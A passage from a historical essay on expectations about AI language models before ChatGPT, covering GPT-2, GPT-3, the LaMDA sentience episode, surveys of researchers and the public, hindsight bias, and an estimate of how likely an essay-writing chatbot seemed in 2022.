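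OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019. In an experiment by researchers at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones from The New York Times, though a person had helped select GPT-2's articles. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. The fear of convincing fake text was reasonable, but the harm did not come as soon as the headlines implied, so readers who remembered them had some reason to discount the next warning.

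### GPT-3 and the robot's opinion piece

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 with much less ceremony. Brown and colleagues reported that people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The excitement about GPT-3 came in July, when developers with early access posted demonstrations on Twitter, such as a tool that turned plain descriptions into code for web pages. Sam Altman replied that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much." He wrote that the model still made very silly mistakes and was only an early glimpse of what AI would do. Chief executives rarely play down their own products, but Altman was also making a strong prediction about later ones.

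In September The Guardian (2020) published an essay by GPT-3 under the headline *A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?* In a note at the end, the newspaper explained that GPT-3's instructions had included the theme and the opening lines, and that editors had assembled the piece from the best parts of eight attempts. Critics called the headline misleading and objected that readers could not judge the model without seeing all eight.

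In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis selected examples of GPT-3's failures. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague ran their tests. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and in GPT-3's continuation the person drinks it and dies. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model did not understand what it was writing about.

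GPT-3 could have produced both the best and the worst sample on the same afternoon. Neither showed how often the model succeeded or how it compared with a smaller one. Brown and colleagues had reported both, but benchmark scores make a much duller news story than a machine expressing opinions.

### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

Google announced LaMDA, its language model for conversation, in May 2021 without releasing it to the public. In a January 2022 paper, Google's researchers reported that making the model larger improved the quality of its answers more than their safety and factual accuracy. They also warned that people might share personal thoughts with such systems as if talking to a human.

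Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been testing whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient, or able to feel. The Washington Post (2022) reported his claim on 11 June in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. Lemoine published a transcript in which LaMDA wrote that it was afraid of being turned off. He had combined several conversations and edited his own questions, but said he had not edited the model's answers.

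Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and that the evidence did not support it. The company suspended Lemoine and fired him in July. Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts". Emily Bender told the Post that people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind text written by machines. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, also in the Post, wrote that they had warned Google about this.

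The critics were right about the evidence. People write about fearing death, so a model trained on human writing will too, whether or not it feels anything. But most of the argument was about sentience, which is a separate question from capability. That same week, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who had dismissed Lemoine's claim, wrote in The Economist that talking to LaMDA increasingly felt like talking to something intelligent, an observation closer to the question of what such models would soon be able to do.

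Five months before ChatGPT's release, anyone could read a long, fluent conversation with a machine, but hardly anyone outside Google could check how typical it was. The conversation does not seem to have changed researchers' expectations. AI Impacts opened its 2022 survey the day after the Post's story, and the aggregate forecast for human-level AI was still 2060.

### Asking researchers and the public the same questions

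For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Some of the questions came from 2023 surveys of the British public, which makes the two groups' answers to those questions easier to compare.

Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives. But the two groups agreed on the top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When researchers described their biggest worry in their own words, only 3% named existential risk.

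Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year after the British public. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and the rest, which makes the mix of countries less of a problem. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed replies from about 4% of the people they invited.

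In an interview with Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam discussed recent surveys of more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Job losses from AI greatly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of the experts. Nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of Americans said they did, almost the same share as in December 2022. The experts may have been closer to the truth about actual use, since people overlook uses such as spam filters, but they misjudged how often other people think they use AI. Yam also noted that many people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when describing AI's risks.

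No comparison of this quality between the public and researchers exists for the years before ChatGPT. In June 2018, members of the American public estimated when human-level machines would arrive, while researchers from around the world gave their estimates in 2016 and late 2019. On the effects of such machines, each member of the public chose one outcome, whereas each researcher divided 100% among several. The 12% of Americans who chose "extremely bad" therefore cannot be compared with the average probability of 9% that researchers gave it.

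The largest gap concerns scaling. Language researchers answered a question about it in 2022. In a more recent survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. None of these polls asked the public a similar question, and in 2018 most Americans did not recognize Google Translate as AI.

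## Combining records to recover what was uncertain

Each kind of record covers only part of what people expected before ChatGPT, so we have to combine several to learn how uncertain they were. For example, in the summer of 2022, how likely did informed people think it was that a general chatbot would write passable school essays within a year? Almost everyone who considers this question today knows that ChatGPT was writing them by December.

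### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much this knowledge matters in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group then gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of those groups.

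On average, students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, and students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read a false report that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who had no report. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, people rated an outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened, by an average of 11 percentage points.

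Fischhoff then told other students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still about 9 points too high. The error was almost the same when he asked students to guess how people who had not been told the outcome had answered. In a separate study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their predictions weeks or months later. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

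*Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers on hindsight bias. But attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. In one failure, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The two failures may be the same study, because both looked at depressive symptoms and report the result in nearly the same words.

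The effect may also be less general than psychologists assumed. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study of 351 researchers who presented posters at conferences. Registering their plans in advance made no difference to how much they said they had expected their results. This evidence is indirect because it relies on what the researchers said afterwards. Still, the estimates are too far apart for anyone to correct a recollection by subtracting a standard number of points.

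### Interviews given after ChatGPT

A researcher's claim after ChatGPT that "I always expected this" may reflect hindsight bias, so it needs support from an earlier document. Hindsight bias does not explain why other people say they were surprised, so their statements deserve more weight. Planned Obsolescence quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who told a Senate hearing in 2023 that "I and many others have been surprised".

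Bengio's account is good evidence of his own surprise but weaker evidence of surprise among the "many others", since Fischhoff's students misjudged other people's earlier opinions about as badly as their own. A witness who wants AI regulation also has a reason to stress how suddenly the technology improved, and journalists are more likely to report that someone was astonished than that someone was not.

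*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

Working from documents avoids faulty memories, but the historian still chooses the documents. Fischhoff's students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, and their ratings depended on which outcome they believed had happened. Those who read that the British had won thought it very important that British officers had learned caution from their defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won did not. Similarly, a reader of Greg Brockman's 2018 testimony to Congress now notices his one sentence about GPT-1, although he said more about a video game.

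### Fixing the question and the date

The essay question is too vague to answer until its terms are defined. Here, "general chatbot" means a conversational program that anyone could use and that was not built specifically for essays. "Passable" means that a secondary-school teacher would usually pass the essay. "Informed people" are machine learning researchers and people who had tested language models themselves. The forecast date is any day from June to August 2022, and the deadline is 31 August 2023.

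The definition of "passable" matters most. ChatGPT could usually write an essay that would pass, but the researcher surveys used a higher standard, an essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". In 2023 Alexander thought that AI had met this standard, and Levermore did not. Under a copy of Levermore's article on LessWrong, a commenter gave a ChatGPT essay "a 5 - maybe a 6", and Levermore replied that GPT-4 probably did meet the standard.

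How likely the event really was in 2022 is a separate question from how likely people thought it was. ChatGPT's release is some evidence about the actual likelihood, because likely things happen more often than unlikely ones, but it is no evidence about what people thought.

### Dating the records

Only records from before 30 November 2022 count, so each one needs a reliable date. A survey also needs the date its respondents answered, because it may be published years later. The preprint server arXiv stamps each version of a paper with a date, and the stamp on the survey by Zhang and colleagues is 8 June 2022, four days before AI Impacts opened its own survey. But Zhang's respondents answered in late 2019 and early 2020, before GPT-3 existed, so their answers aren't evidence of what researchers expected in the summer of 2022.

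A later document can also contain earlier evidence. Alexander wrote in 2023, but his table gives answers that researchers submitted between 12 June and 3 August 2022. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone can check his table against them. It has also put the earlier questionnaire online in *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, though that copy lacks some of the rules for who saw which question.

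Several records help to date the writing of Mike Sharples, a professor of educational technology at the Open University who warned about AI essays in spring 2022. He posted a Twitter thread that May, and a reader's copy on a personal website would preserve the text if his account were deleted. One of his posts on an LSE blog includes a screenshot whose file name gives the date 9 June 2022, so that version of the post is no older than that. The LSE's repository recorded another of his posts on 6 September 2022, so he had written it by then. His journal article, *Automated Essay Writing*, gives its acceptance date as 26 June 2022.

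Web pages change without notice, and the dated copies in archives such as the Wayback Machine are often the only way to recover an earlier version. One copy of Levermore's article gives the 2016 respondents a Brier score of 0.19 and another gives 0.21, because he changed his mind about two tasks two days after publishing.

Forecasting sites keep the best logs because their software records each forecast and when it was made. Readers can still draw different conclusions from the same log. Metaculus reviewed its own record of 10,497 forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. It objected that an outside analysis, which gave it a poor Brier score of 0.237, had used only a small subset of this data. Metaculus has an interest in looking accurate, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

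### Who spoke, and who is missing

Sharples says openly in the article that the idea came to him while he was thinking of ways to promote a book about computers as storytellers. He also quotes a May 2020 warning from Turnitin, which sells plagiarism detection, about an "oncoming AI wave" in which students push a button and the computer writes their paper. Both had something to gain from attention to the problem, so the parts of their evidence that others can check, such as the sample essays, deserve more weight than their warnings.

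Neither the slogan "oncoming wave" nor Sharples's argument included a probability. The slogan is compatible with almost any date. Sharples argued, with examples, that students could already generate essays cheaply and that teachers would struggle to detect them. The survey respondents gave years and percentages but no reasons. A historian who puts a number on Sharples's view has to guess, and should label the number as a guess.

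Some groups of researchers are missing from the records more often than others. Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were only 61% as likely as the average invitee to answer their 2023 survey, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. If the same was true in 2022, that year's survey under-represented the people closest to the largest models. Any internal chats among OpenAI's staff about the model behind ChatGPT are mostly private or gone, and lawsuits tend to bring out only the messages that help one side's case.

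The largest group missing from the records is people who never made a prediction, which includes most researchers. Someone who had no opinion about school essays in June 2022 left no record, and that absence is easy to mistake for doubt.

Successful predictions are also easier to find than failed ones, because people repeat them. Anyone who searches the 2016 survey for essays finds an accurate prediction, a median date of 2023. The same respondents were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within six years, and Alexander found in 2023 that it had not. In 2022, researchers again expected AI to master Angry Birds sooner than any other task. Reading a whole list of predictions fixed in advance, instead of searching it for the outcome, reveals such failures.

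A few people have kept lists of their own forecasts. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published forecasts for 2017 and graded them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). His Brier score was 0.22, slightly better than always answering 50%. He did best when he knew the subject or could extend a numerical trend, and worse when he had relied on a few optimistic experts.

### What the records support

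These are the most useful records for the essay question.

| Record | Date | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | The median date for high-grade essays was 2025 | High grades rather than a pass, and nothing about a public release |
| Sharples | May to July 2022 | GPT-3 could already write a "mediocre to good" short essay | One person's judgement, with no probability |
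| Professors' blind grades, which Sharples cites | Before 26 June 2022 | GPT-3 could pass some university assignments | Very few essays |
| The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site | 23 May 2022 | Sharples's warning had reached the general press | No forecast |
| Steinhardt's and Metaculus's benchmark forecasts | July 2022 | Some people expected language models to improve quickly | Mathematics and multiple-choice tests, not essays |
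| Survey of language researchers | May to June 2022 | Few thought that scale alone would solve every language problem | No dates |

The professors' grades measured what GPT-3 could already do, rather than what people forecast. The education website EduRef gave college professors essays by people and by GPT-3 without saying that a machine had written some. In research methods, GPT-3 got a C, while the human essays got a B and a D. In law, it got a B−, and the human grades ranged from A− to F. In American history, its grades were about the same as the human writers', but it failed creative writing.

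Sharples's own sample was a critique of "learning styles" that GPT-3 wrote on its first attempt. It was fluent and coherent but cited a paper that does not exist. In *Original essays written in seconds* (2022), he and the computer scientist Rafael Pérez y Pérez described how a student could get 750 words for about six cents. They wrote in Times Higher Education that July that "all that is possible now".

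By then, people who had tested GPT-3 mainly wondered whether a company would put such a model into a chatbot that anyone could use, not whether a machine could write a passable essay.

The survey gives the only number for researchers in general. Its median of 2025 means a 50% chance within about three years, and converting this to a one-year chance requires an assumption. If the chance was the same every year, the one-year figure is 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 21%. But the 2016 respondents' estimates for the same task rose slowly at first, with a 10% chance after two years, 50% after seven and 90% after fifteen. Scaling those times so that the 50% point falls at three years gives about 12% in the first year.

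The 12% to 21% figure is for essays that earn high grades. Most respondents would surely have given a higher chance to an essay that merely passed, especially if they had seen what GPT-3 could do. No record shows how much higher, so the range has to be wide, perhaps 30% to 80%. The chance that a company would then release such a model as a public chatbot is also a matter of judgement, and is assumed here to be 60% to 80%. OpenAI already sold access to GPT-3 to anyone who signed up, but Google was keeping LaMDA to itself, and Gwern expected other large companies to be just as cautious.

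Multiplying the low figures gives 18% (0.3 × 0.6), and multiplying the high ones gives 64% (0.8 × 0.8). So a typical machine learning researcher who thought about the question in summer 2022 would probably have answered between 20% and 65%. Someone who had studied GPT-3's essays might have put the chance of a passable essay at 90%, and so the chance of the whole event at roughly 55% to 70%.

The range is wide, but it rules out some popular accounts. Informed people generally did not think the event was nearly impossible, and few can have thought it certain. Someone who now remembers being 95% sure is claiming to have known more than the public evidence supported, though an OpenAI employee might have had good reason for that confidence.

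Nobody seems to have recorded a probability for this exact event, so both steps of the calculation rely on judgement. If the surveyed tasks went to equal numbers of people, only about 90 respondents answered the one on essays. They were asked when such a system would be feasible, not when one would be released, so some may have expected a usable system later than their dates suggest. The two probabilities may also not be independent, because a person who believed that models would improve quickly may also have expected companies to release them quickly.

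### When records seem to clash

The 2016 survey scored fairly well and the forecasters in Hypermind's 2021 contest did badly on language models, but on closer inspection the survey's forecasts were not better than the contest's. It would have been odd if they were, since the survey paid nothing and took a few minutes, while the contest offered prizes.

The survey's respectable average combines overestimates of AI's progress in games and robotics with underestimates of its progress in language. According to Levermore's table, respondents gave at least a 50% chance to four tasks that AI had not managed by early 2023. Three were games (StarCraft, Angry Birds, and Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice) and the fourth was folding laundry. They gave a low chance to six tasks that AI had managed. One was constructing a new view of a scene from a video, and the other five involved language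 or code: transcribing speech, writing simple programs, explaining a computer's moves in a game, and answering two kinds of difficult question.

On language, then, the survey and the contest made the same mistake, and the contest had no questions about laundry to balance it.

The length of the forecast also mattered, because a forecaster can be right about the average pace over several years and still be badly wrong about any one year. Levermore checked the survey after six and a half years, long enough for sudden jumps and quiet periods to even out. The contest's first results came after about ten months, and the jump on MATH came at the end of that period.

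Sharples thought that machines could already write student essays, while the researchers' median date was 2025, but they were using different standards. If Sharples was right that GPT-3's essays were mediocre to good, the researchers could also have been right that consistently high grades were still to come. GPT-4 reached the public in March 2023, so the researchers' median date seems to have been about two years too late, rather than the three years that a direct comparison with Sharples would suggest.

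### Recording expectations in advance

Future historians should have better evidence. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, and prints each question in full with its results. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. All of them can answer the same question in the same month, which no survey from before ChatGPT allowed.

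The organizers also repeat questions with the same wording, so readers can see whether panelists changed their minds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on the eighth round in June 2026, describes a repeated question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which panelists had first answered in the summer of 2025. An earlier round, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered how far AI would speed up its own development and how that would affect technology companies' value and hiring.

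Even a good log can be summarized badly. After the fifth round, in February 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's blog post about when AI would match superforecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it wrote that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views and that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

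The panel does not solve the problem of private knowledge, because an employee who has seen an unreleased model may have to stay out of the survey or answer as if they had not seen it. The organizers also have to guess which questions will matter. Pew's 2021 poll left out programs that write, and a panel in 2022 might easily have asked about driverless cars without asking about students using AI for homework.
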